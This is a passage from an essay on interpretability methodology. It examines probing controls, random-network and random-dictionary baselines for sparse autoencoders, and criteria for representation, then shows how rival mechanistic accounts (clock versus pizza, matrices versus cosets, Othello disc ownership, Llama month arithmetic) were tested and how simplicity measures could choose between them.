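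*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for bearing little resemblance to language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it only one tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.5% accuracy on the control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. That gap, called selectivity, would have ranked it as the least selective probe in the study, but the other tests suggested the opposite. The method assumes that activations contain no information about the control task's random tags. But the tags depend on word identity, which activations usually contain, so low selectivity may partly reflect how easily a probe can identify the word.

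A control is more useful when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an activation from one run into another, called patching, will succeed. Patching works more often with states from early in the model's written reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure.

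A probe for the sentiment direction could plausibly score well by recognising the film rather than the sentiment. To test this, a researcher could give each film a random label and train a second probe to predict that label from reviews. If the second probe did almost as well as the sentiment probe, recognising films might explain both scores.

### Dead salmon and untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that appeared to predict the emotional situations. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of tests. Ten thousand tests on pure noise, each with a 5% false positive rate, will produce about 500 positive results.

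*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem with a deeper cause. Its explanations are often non-identifiable, so correcting for the number of tests would not be enough. As a demonstration, the researchers gave the language model BERT random weights and collected its activations for 300 film-review texts. Several of the main directions of variation correlated with sentiment, and a simple probe predicted sentiment with some success.

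Their remedy is to apply the same method to many randomised copies of the network. If B copies give scores, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1).

The researchers tested sentiment probes on 1,000 texts and compared each layer of the trained BERT with 20 random copies. Every trained layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. The middle layers did pass the test for parts of speech, so it doesn't reject everything.

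The test is demanding because it uses only 20 copies. The smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer must beat all 20 to pass at the 5% level; beating 19 gives a p-value of 0.095. The trained network's advantage also grew in the later layers. BERT may therefore learn something about sentiment, but I think the accuracy of these probes is poor evidence that it does.

An untrained network can pass a sentiment probe because the word "awful" enters the network as the same vector each time, and random layers can preserve much of the difference between that vector and those of other words. Sentiment is readable from the resulting activations, so the untrained baseline doesn't refute the claim that sentiment is linearly readable. It does count against the further claim that training created what the probe detects.

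### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on SAEs. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, some trained and some with random weights. For each SAE, they sampled 100 features, had a language model describe each one, and measured how well the description predicted where the feature was active.

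In many settings, the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones. The gap was narrower in larger models. As a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word occurred, and the scores fell to about chance. Scores above chance therefore require some regularity in the input, but not a trained network.

The features of trained and random networks differed more than their scores did. One feature in an untrained network was active on the word "trainers", whether it meant people, shoes or machines. Such a feature is easy to describe accurately. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, while one equally active on eight has 3 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers. In random networks,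 it generally stayed lower and did not show the same rise.

A high description score is therefore reasonable evidence that the description predicts a feature's activity, but weak evidence that the network learned the feature, because untrained networks often produce similar scores. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models.

### Random dictionaries

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised parts of the SAE rather than the network. In one baseline, the dictionary's directions stayed fixed at random values while the encoder learned. In a second, the encoder's directions were fixed at random values instead, and the dictionary learned. In a third, called soft-frozen, each dictionary direction could move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point had to stay at or above 0.8.

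Most of the comparisons below come from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google:

- Reconstruction: a trained SAE explained 85% of the variance. The soft-frozen version explained 79%, the one with a fixed dictionary 58%, and the one with a fixed encoder 60%.
- Descriptions: these scored 0.90 for a trained SAE and 0.88 for a soft-frozen one.
- Finding a concept with a single feature: accuracy was 0.70 with a trained dictionary and 0.70 with a fixed random one. With a fixed encoder it was 0.65, and guessing would give 0.50.
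- Editing one fact without disturbing others: trained SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74 and soft-frozen ones up to 0.78. Fixed random dictionaries scored 0.57 to 0.62.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard measures are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. The third result is the most striking example of irrelevant conjunction. If random directions give the same accuracy as learned ones, the accuracy doesn't support the claim that the learned directions are the network's own. Random directions can score well because, among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance, and the encoder still learns when each one should be active.

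The soft-frozen results are less damaging than they look. A direction that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point can still turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the soft-frozen dictionary can learn a lot. The fixed dictionaries are a purer control, and they did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing.

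In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs on artificial data, where the true features are known. They generated activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while the other three recovered almost none but still explained about 67% of the variance. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found the true features.

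### Observation, intervention and counterfactuals

Controls make a test stricter, but they don't change the kind of question it can be used to answer. Joshi and colleagues use computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder to distinguish three kinds of question. They apply the ladder to refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request, but it applies equally to sentiment.

If we observe that v predicts the sentiment of a review, we can conclude that sentiment is decodable from this layer. This correlation doesn't show that the model uses v, because an earlier layer could encode something else that affects both v and the output.

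If adding v to the activation makes the model's text more positive, the intervention shows that changing this layer affects sentiment under the conditions we tested. It doesn't show that v is the model's only mechanism for sentiment, or that adding v will have the same effect on unfamiliar text.

A counterfactual question is about a particular case. If a network misread a sarcastic review, for example, we can ask what change to its activation would have led it to the right answer. The answer holds only for that run. Extending it to other reviews requires a model of how the network's parts work together.

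Many published claims are stronger than their evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues point out that researchers claim an SAE's features are a unique set of concepts on the basis of reconstruction error and feature descriptions, which are both observational evidence. Circuit studies do use interventions, but a change in behaviour after a circuit is removed doesn't show that the circuit is the only possible location of that behaviour.

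Some counterfactual claims seem verifiable without controlled supervision, although Joshi and colleagues regard such claims as largely unverifiable without it. A network with fixed weights and no random sampling gives the same output each time it runs on the same input, so we can rerun the sarcastic review with a different activation and see how the output changes. It is much harder to find out what the activation would have been if the reviewer had disliked the film and everything else had stayed the same. That requires pairs of reviews that differ only in sentiment, and someone has to judge whether they do.

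### Information, use and error

Philosophers ask for more than a reliable correlation before they call an internal state a representation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) defines a representation as an internal component whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and so drive appropriate behaviour. The paper distinguishes a representation's vehicle (here, the direction v) from its content (here, sentiment). Researchers often use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

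*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 for when activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

Probes help test the first criterion, that a network's internal states carry information about what they represent. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares this to the way smoke carries information about fire, and cites a probe that read the state of a game board from a language model with an error rate of only 1.7%. But the criterion is easy to meet. Even a randomised BERT carries some information about sentiment, so a successful probe can't establish representation by itself.

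To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers have to intervene on it. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argued that a state which carries information about truth isn't a belief unless it drives behaviour in a way that suits its content. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built new datasets and used interventions to check whether such states affected a model's outputs, as Williams and colleagues describe. One common intervention repeatedly trains a probe and removes the direction it finds, but Harding objects that this can't distinguish the proposed content from a confounder. If removing v also removes information about genre, a change in the output doesn't show whether the model was using the proposed content or genre.

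The third criterion rules out some simple theories of information. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is true only if it is true. Information in this sense can't be false, so a theory that equates representation with information can't allow for mistaken representations. Other definitions of information allow for error.

We can look for misrepresentation in the model's mistakes. Suppose a sarcastic review contains the phrase "What a triumph", v registers the review as positive, and the model predicts a five-star rating. If moving the activation along −v corrects the rating, the mistake plausibly came from a false representation. If v instead registers the review as negative and the model still predicts five stars, the mistake arose somewhere else.

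*Representation in large language models* rejects this criterion because a mostly inaccurate representation can still produce reliable success at a task, so neither accuracy nor error explains behaviour by itself. This is a fair objection to making error part of the definition, but mistakes are still useful evidence, since rival accounts of what is represented often match on easy reviews and differ only on difficult ones.

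They may not differ even there. Someone could say that v represents words of praise and is always correct, even about the sarcastic review, which did contain one. This account predicts the same readings as the claim that v represents sentiment and is sometimes mistaken. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and more readings of the same kind won't solve it. Training the model to rate sarcastic reviews correctly might help. If v represents sentiment, its readings of those reviews should improve, whereas if it represents praise words, it should keep responding to "triumph" while later layers learn to correct for sarcasm.

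## How have rival accounts of the same network been decided?

Researchers who train a small network on arithmetic can write each rival account of it as a formula, calculate where the formulas differ, and test the network there. Similar tests have worked on a network trained on the board game Othello and on a language model. Words like "sentiment" and "praise" are too vague for us to calculate exactly where two accounts of a direction should disagree.

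### Two ways to add on a circle

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1 if there are twelve hours. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reported that a small transformer trained on this task places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues called this algorithm the clock and found a second one, the pizza, in networks of very similar design.

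If there are p numbers, both algorithms start by representing the number a as the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p. The frequency k is a whole number, equal to how many places the point moves round the circle when a rises by 1.

The clock then multiplies coordinates to add the angles:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb,

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

Taking the dot product with (cos wc, sin wc) gives each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c = a + b.

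The pizza averages the two points instead of multiplying. By the sum formulas for sine and cosine, their midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

This point lies along half the angle we want, possibly on the wrong side of the centre. Absolute values solve both problems, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and stays the same if we add half a turn to t. ReLUs can easily compute absolute values. The score for c is then approximately

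|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c).

Both formulas favour the right answer, so it is hard to tell them apart by accuracy. But when c = a + b, the last factor in each is 1, so the clock gives every right answer a score of 1, while the pizza gives it |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which depends on how far apart the two inputs are. On a twelve-hour clock with k = 1, the sums 2 + 2, 1 + 3 and 5 + 11 all come to 4. The pizza's scores for that answer are 1, 0.87 and 0. It fails on the last pair because 5 and 11 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle.

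Zhong and colleagues looked for this pattern in two networks trained on 59 numbers. One was a standard transformer, whose attention can multiply information from different tokens. The other had constant attention, which only adds the tokens together. They measured how much the right answer's score varied among pairs of inputs the same distance apart, relative to its variation over all pairs. This ratio was 0.85 for the standard network and 0.17 for the one with constant attention, as we would expect if the latter's scores depended heavily on distance.

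A second test compared gradients, the rates at which a score changes with each input's embedding. A small change to either embedding has the same effect if the network uses only their sum, but if the network multiplies them, the effect of changing one depends on the other. The gradients for the two inputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with constant attention and 0.33 in the standard transformer.

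The researchers also reduced the constant-attention network's embeddings to one circle at a time. The pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, and the clock formula about 75%. The clock formula did fairly well because the two formulas share a factor, so someone who had tested only the clock formula might have accepted it as a rough description of the network.

The standard transformer didn't fit the clock formula perfectly either. With one circle at a time, its scores varied with a + b, which the formula doesn't predict. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the last step of the algorithm is imperfect. When they varied the strength of attention continuously, some networks fell between the two algorithms, and only about a third of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. The test can therefore distinguish between the clock and the pizza for a particular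 network, but these aren't the only possibilities.

### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, a number might leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder corresponds to a coset, a set of evenly spaced numbers, and 10 is the only number below 91 in both cosets.

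A neuron whose response is a wave can pick out a coset. With 66 numbers and a frequency of 11, the wave cos(2π × 11a/66) peaks equally when a is 0, 6, 12 or any other multiple of 6. With 67 numbers, the wave peaks only at 0, but it is nearly as high at 6 and 61, and slightly lower at 12 and 55. McCracken and colleagues call the numbers at and near the peak an approximate coset. In their algorithm, neurons of several frequencies each raise the scores of an approximate coset that contains the answer, and the right answer scores highest overall because no other number scores well at every frequency.

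They calculate how many frequencies this takes. For n numbers and m frequencies chosen at random, the right answer beats every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With a 90% probability and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough for 59 numbers and seven are enough for 590. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of n, with both constant and learned attention. This prediction could have failed, because networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn about n/2 frequencies, far more than logarithmic growth would give.

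The paper proves that wave-like neurons respond only on approximate cosets, but according to its appendix, any wave satisfies the theorem because the paper defines "approximate coset" so broadly. The evidence that neurons are wave-like matters more. Replacing first-layer neurons with fitted waves generally preserved the networks' accuracy, though later layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula.

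The calculation of m also assumes that each score is a sum of cos w(a + b − c) over the frequencies. This is the clock's formula, and it leaves out the extra factor that distinguishes the pizza from the clock.

McCracken and colleagues compare the two algorithms to versions of the same search procedure that store their data differently. On this view both accounts can be right, because the shared algorithm describes how several frequencies combine to identify an answer, while "clock" and "pizza" describe what happens within one frequency. The difference between clock and pizza still matters for predicting mistakes. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at certain distances between the inputs, while the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on distance.

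### Reading a frequency in several places

Nanda and colleagues found the same few frequencies in a network's weights, activations and attention. This looks a little like the agreement between different methods of counting molecules, but those methods relied on separate physical processes, while the parts of a network feed into one another.

Some of the agreement is guaranteed, because if the embeddings contain only waves of frequency k, any weighted sum of their coordinates is also a wave of frequency k. Finding k in the inputs to the first hidden neurons is therefore not additional evidence once k has been found in the embeddings.

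Agreement with the outputs is more informative, because a nonlinear step can create new frequencies and the network learns its output weights separately. The readings can even differ. The network with constant attention had three extra circles in its embeddings, and averaging the points on one of them gives

½(cos 2wa + cos 2wb) = cos w(a − b) cos w(a + b).

The embeddings form circles with twice the frequency that appears in the sum a + b. Zhong and colleagues found that the scores from these circles matched a formula based on the lower frequency, although the circles had little effect on the network's final answers.

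For the main circles, each frequency was read from the embeddings and used to predict the scores, and the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance this way. But the task makes some of this agreement likely. If a score depends only on a + b − c, as it does in the clock, then a, b and c must all have the same frequency. Both algorithms also predict matching frequencies on their main circles, so the match supports the wave description but doesn't favour either algorithm.

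### Matrices or cosets

The next dispute concerned networks that learn to combine permutations. A permutation of five items is one of the 120 ways of reordering them. The network receives two permutations, x and y, and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying y and then x. Mathematicians call the set of permutations with this operation a group.

In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed that such networks use representations in the mathematical sense. A representation assigns each permutation a matrix so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the permutations. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for x and y and multiplies them. It then scores each possible answer z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for xyz⁻¹. The trace is largest when z = xy.

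Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. In their account, a typical neuron helps to check one fact about the combined permutation, such as whether it moves the item in position 5 to position 1. Suppose y moves that item to position j, and x moves the item in position i to position 1. The combined permutation passes the check exactly when i = j. The neuron takes the value 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for i = 1 to 5 and subtracts the corresponding value for j, so the result is zero exactly when i = j. There are 25 such checks, and together they identify the permutation. The permutations that pass a given check form a coset.

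The two accounts can give the same scores, up to a constant. In one of the representations, which uses 4 × 4 matrices, the trace of a permutation's matrix is the number of items the permutation leaves in place, minus 1. The trace is 4 for the permutation that moves nothing and 2 for one that swaps two items. On the coset account, the network scores z by counting the cosets that contain both z and xy. For these 25 checks, that count is the number of items that z and xy send to the same position, which equals the number that xyz⁻¹ leaves in place. This is always 1 more than the trace for xyz⁻¹, so we can't tell from the scores which account is right.

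Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five items and found that nearly every neuron's input was more uniform within the cosets of some subgroup than across all permutations. Removing the neurons that didn't fit this pattern changed the accuracy of only two networks. They found no evidence that the networks stored or multiplied matrices representing the permutations, except for a very simple representation that records whether a permutation is odd or even.

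Stander and colleagues' account also predicted that replacing the ReLU with an absolute value would help. After the ReLU, a single neuron can't distinguish a negative total from zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the opposite sign. Switching to an absolute value kept accuracy at 100% and lowered the loss. Stander and colleagues point out that the matrix account doesn't predict this improvement.

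### One structure, two descriptions

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both groups had partly described. Five vectors can be evenly spaced in four dimensions, just as the four corners of a tetrahedron are in three. The 4 × 4 matrices for the permutations shuffle these five vectors.

In the trained networks, a typical weight for a permutation g has the form a·ρ(g)b, where ρ(g) is the matrix, a is a fixed vector and b is one of the five vectors that the matrices shuffle. The weight is built from the entries of ρ(g), as Chughtai and colleagues observed. It also depends only on which of the five vectors ρ(g) turns b into, so it is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed. Wu and colleagues prove that any function with both properties must have this form.

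The two observations fit together for a single neuron's weights, but neither is enough alone, since some functions have one property and not the other. The earlier accounts also didn't fully explain how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues didn't explain how the ReLUs multiply matrices. In the coset account, many sets of weights would give a total of zero in the right cases, including some that would make the network perform badly.

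The new account also explained why networks learn one of the two representations that use 4 × 4 matrices much more often than the other, a difference that had puzzled researchers. The smallest set of vectors that the common representation permutes has five members, while the smallest set for the rarer one has ten. A complete circuit needs at least one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors, so it takes at least 25 neurons for the common representation and 100 for the rarer one. Across all the representations, the order of how often networks learn them follows the size of these sets, not the size of the matrices.

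Wu and colleagues found the earlier interventions less convincing. They repeated them on a network where they knew the coset account couldn't hold, and the results went in the same direction. Passing these tests was therefore weak evidence for the coset account, though failing them might have refuted it.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues then used each explanation to try to prove that the network was accurate. With 120 permutations there are 14,400 pairs of inputs, and a computer can run the network on all of them. But if we understand the network, we should be able to guarantee its accuracy with less work than checking every pair. A proof that does this is called a compact proof.

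The method has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads the others in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs of inputs for which the lead is larger than this possible difference.

If the idealised lead is 10 and the difference can reduce it by at most 7, the real network must give the right answer. If the difference could reduce it by 12, the method guarantees nothing for that pair, even if the network answers correctly. A wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the program calculates the difference from the real weights.

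The idealised network in the new account is so symmetrical that its output on one pair determines its output on every other pair. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input.

Wu and colleagues tested 100 networks trained on permutations of five items. Their account guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. The guarantee was zero for roughly half the networks, which brought the average down to 50.4%. The coset account gave no guarantee for any network. Every network was almost perfectly accurate, so these figures measure the explanations rather than the networks' performance.

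Many of the failures had identifiable causes. In some networks, the vector a differed between neurons that should have shared it, and in others, neurons for some pairs of vectors were missing. These problems affected 45 of the 100 networks, and the average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7%. The failed proofs exposed real gaps in the researchers' understanding, even though every network had passed the two earlier tests of individual neurons.

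A high guarantee supports an explanation more strongly than a guarantee of zero counts against it. To turn the coset account into a proof, the researchers had to assume the worst about everything it left open, and they acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been too pessimistic. Even a high guarantee can't distinguish between two descriptions that lead to the same idealised weights, because both lead to the same compact proof.

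### Black and white, or mine and yours

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board. They found that a non-linear probe could predict the contents of each square from the transformer's activations with few errors, while linear probes for black and white did much worse. In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes worked well if they instead classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

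Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between describing a disc as black or white and describing it as "mine" or "yours". Let s be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Then m = s × t is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and we can recover the colour from s = m × t.

This translation is exact but not linear. Suppose the activation stores m on one axis and t on another. Black discs are then at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). No straight line separates these two groups, so a linear probe can't read colour reliably. It can easily read "mine", because all the "mine" points have m = 1. If the network stored s and t instead, a linear probe could easily read colour but not ownership.

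The test works only if it includes positions from both players' turns, because "mine" and "black" refer to the same discs whenever black is about to move.

The result shows that two labels can carry the same information, once we know whose turn it is, and still imply different things about how a network works. "Mine or yours" is a substantive description here because a later layer can read ownership with a single dot product but needs an extra nonlinear step to read colour. This coding also suits the task, since it makes the rule for legal moves the same for both players. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg could also change the network's predicted moves by shifting activations along their probes' directions, which is evidence that later layers use this coding.

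A non-linear probe can find information about colour, so the linear probes don't show that it is missing. The choice between the labels depends on treating linear readability as special. If we allowed any invertible map, both labels would pass.

### How Llama counts months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (May 2026) that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It was natural to expect a language model to move six places round a circle of twelve months instead, because language models arrange months and weekdays in circles, and small transformers trained on modular addition compute with circles.

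Both methods give February, so the researchers needed questions with the same answer but different sums. "Two months after January" and "seven months after August" are both March, but the sums are 3 and 15. On a circle of twelve months, both calculations end at the same point. If Llama uses ordinary addition, its activations should still distinguish 3 from 15 before it outputs the month.

Feucht and colleagues copied part of Llama's activation from a months question into a plain addition prompt of the form "a + b =" and recorded the number it gave. Questions with the same month but different sums produced different numbers. More than 60% of the copies produced the expected sum, counting answers that were 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. None made the model answer with a month. When Llama had answered the months question wrongly, 63% of the copies still produced the right sum, which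 is 30 for a question like "twenty months after October". For many of these questions, the model had apparently added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

Copying in the other direction also worked. When the activation for "6 + 8 =" was copied into a months question, the model tended to answer February. On months questions, it gave the predicted answer about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly.

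The researchers used distributed alignment search to choose which part of the activation to copy, and trained it separately on each task. For months, they trained it only to produce the right month, so it was not rewarded for keeping 3 and 15 apart, since both give the same month. This makes it less likely that the search learned the addition itself, so the transfer between tasks is better evidence than a high score on one task would have been.

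Other measurements fit the same account. At the last token, swaps could control the answer from layer 18, but probes didn't reliably find a circle of months there until layers 22 to 25. At layer 18, the activations instead contained waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. Probes trained on plain addition could also steer the answers about months, weekdays and hours, although the steering had to be ten times the normal size of the waves.

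Much of the network's addition was traced to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's feed-forward neurons. Switching these off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the layer's other feed-forward neurons instead reduced it only to 86%.

Feucht and colleagues found the circle of months at the token that names the month, but Llama doesn't seem to use it to add. The result covers one model and only questions that count forwards, and they didn't work out how the model converts 14 to February.

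### What decided each case

| Rival accounts | What both predict | Evidence that separated or joined them |
|---|---|---|
| Clock and pizza | The right answer, with matching frequencies | How the right answer's score depends on the distance between the inputs |
| Matrices and cosets | Scores that rise and fall together | A theorem joined the two accounts of single neurons, and failed proofs exposed gaps in how the neurons combine |
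| Black or white, and mine or yours | The same contents for each square, given the turn | Linear probes on positions from both players' turns |
| Circular and base-10 addition of months | The right month | Copying activations from questions with the same month but different sums |

Interventions worked well for Llama because the two accounts predicted different numbers after the same copy. They were much less useful for permutations, where a network that didn't fit the coset account responded much like networks that seemed to fit it. Deciding between accounts depended on someone working out what the rival account predicted for the same experiment, or trying the experiment on a network where the favoured account was known to fail.

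## Which criteria can choose between decompositions that tests do not separate?

The clock and pizza algorithms gave the right answer different scores, so an experiment could tell them apart. If nobody can find such a difference between two decompositions, researchers have to choose on other grounds or leave the choice open. Poincaré's *Science and Hypothesis* describes a similar problem in physics, where many curves fit the same measurements and even physicists who doubt that nature is simple usually pick the simplest. Having to choose doesn't make the simplest curve correct, so Poincaré wanted a further reason to believe a simple law. He thought physicists had one when the law fitted so many cases that its success could hardly be luck.

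### Counting bits

One way to measure simplicity is description length, the number of bits needed to write down an explanation and then correct its mistakes:

total length = bits for the decomposition + bits for its errors.

Suppose a network gives yes-or-no answers to 1,000 inputs. Decomposition A takes 200 bits to write down and gets 10 answers wrong. Ten bits are enough to name one input in 1,000, so correcting the errors takes another 100 bits, for a total of 300. Decomposition B takes 260 bits and makes no errors, so it is the better choice by total length, even though it takes more bits to write down. If A had made only five errors, its total would have been 250, and A would have been the better choice.

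A short total is evidence of a real regularity. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of 1,000 answers but fewer than 2²⁶¹ descriptions of at most 260 bits, so almost no list has a description that short. This argument meets Poincaré's demand, but it supports A and B about equally. Both are far shorter than the 1,000 bits of a plain list, and the argument gives little reason to prefer 250 bits to 260.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied description length to sparse autoencoders. To send one activation, we name the active dictionary entries and say how strong each one is. With L₀ active entries in a dictionary of D, and B bits for each strength, this takes at most about

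L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits.

Sending an activation through an SAE on GPT-2 takes 1,405 bits per token, with 65 of 25,000 entries active and 7 bits for each strength. Sending all 768 numbers in the activation directly takes 5,376 bits. The comparison is slightly biased towards the SAE, because it loses 7% of the variance and the direct method loses none.

At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, with only one entry active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues give this a length of 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied two terms that their formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, which is still longer than the SAE's code but much shorter than the direct method's. The dictionary's size is a better argument against it. The calculation leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary itself, because they become negligible when spread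 over enough data. That is reasonable for 25,000 entries, but no amount of data could make the bits for about 10⁶⁰² entries negligible.

The researchers also trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and compared the ones that had the same reconstruction error. Narrow dictionaries with many active entries learned small fragments of digits, and very wide ones learned something close to whole digits. The shortest description came from a dictionary in between, whose entries looked like pen strokes. This result is encouraging because people draw digits in strokes, but the only check was how the entries looked.

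### The choice of code

Description length and sparsity can favor different decompositions, and description length depends on the code we use. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two properties, A and B, that are each either present or absent. One dictionary has an entry for each property, and another has three entries, for A alone, B alone, and A and B together. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly.

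In the table, A and B are each present 10% of the time. In the first three rows they are independent, so they occur together 1% of the time. In the last three rows they occur together 8% of the time.

| | Two entries | Three entries |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: average number active | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Independent: bits, each entry coded separately | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| Independent: bits, all entries coded together | 0.938 | 0.938 |
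| Usually together: average number active | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Usually together: bits, each entry coded separately | 0.938 | 0.685 |
| Usually together: bits, all entries coded together | 0.680 | 0.680 |

Sparsity always favours three entries. If we code each entry separately, description length favours two entries when A and B are independent and three when they usually occur together. Ayonrinde and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it discourages needless feature splitting. But if we code all the entries together, the two dictionaries always have the same description length, because each combination of A and B corresponds to exactly one pattern of active entries in either dictionary.

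The argument for separate codes is that people need to understand each feature without considering all the others at once. This is a good reason to use separate codes in a description that people will read, but it isn't evidence that the network represents A and B separately.

The choice of language can still affect which decomposition has the shorter description, even if we use a general-purpose programming language instead of a code designed for SAEs. The shortest programs for the same decomposition in two such languages differ in length by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the languages. This constant hardly matters when two descriptions differ by millions of bits, but it can easily outweigh a difference of ten bits.

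Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation posits, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. They acknowledge that the ranking of explanations can depend on the measure and that interpretability has no agreed measure. They also say that description length makes SAE explanations unique, but the ties in the table show that this depends on which code is used.

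Méloux and colleagues raise a more basic objection by asking whether we should reject an entirely different explanation just because it has one more node than its rival. In their small networks, simplicity didn't single out one explanation. Turning lengths into probabilities shows how harsh such a rule would be. The usual method gives a description of L bits a prior probability of 2⁻ᴸ. Naming one node out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, so adding one node would make an explanation 1,024 times less probable before we had looked at the network. To justify such odds, we would need to know that training strongly favours small mechanisms. In the small network with two copies of its input, A and B, interventions refuted the smaller circuits, which is a reason not to assume this.

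### How flexible an alignment map should be

Researchers can also judge the simplicity of the alignment map instead of the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved that almost any algorithm fits if we allow every invertible map. A more flexible map can only improve the best possible fit, so a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is weaker evidence when the map is complex.

Suppose a map picks out one direction in an activation of 768 numbers. The direction has 767 free numbers, which take about 6,100 bits to write down at 8 bits each. Each swap with a yes-or-no result gives at most one bit. A perfect score on the 1,000 swaps used to find the direction is therefore weak evidence for the map, which could have stored all the results. Success on many thousands of new swaps would be much better evidence.

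Measuring accuracy at several levels of complexity is more informative than reporting a single score. Researchers can take the same measurements for a network with random weights and for rival algorithms. If rotations work in the trained network but fail in the random one, while a large reversible network works in both, then the success of the rotations is the result that needs explaining.

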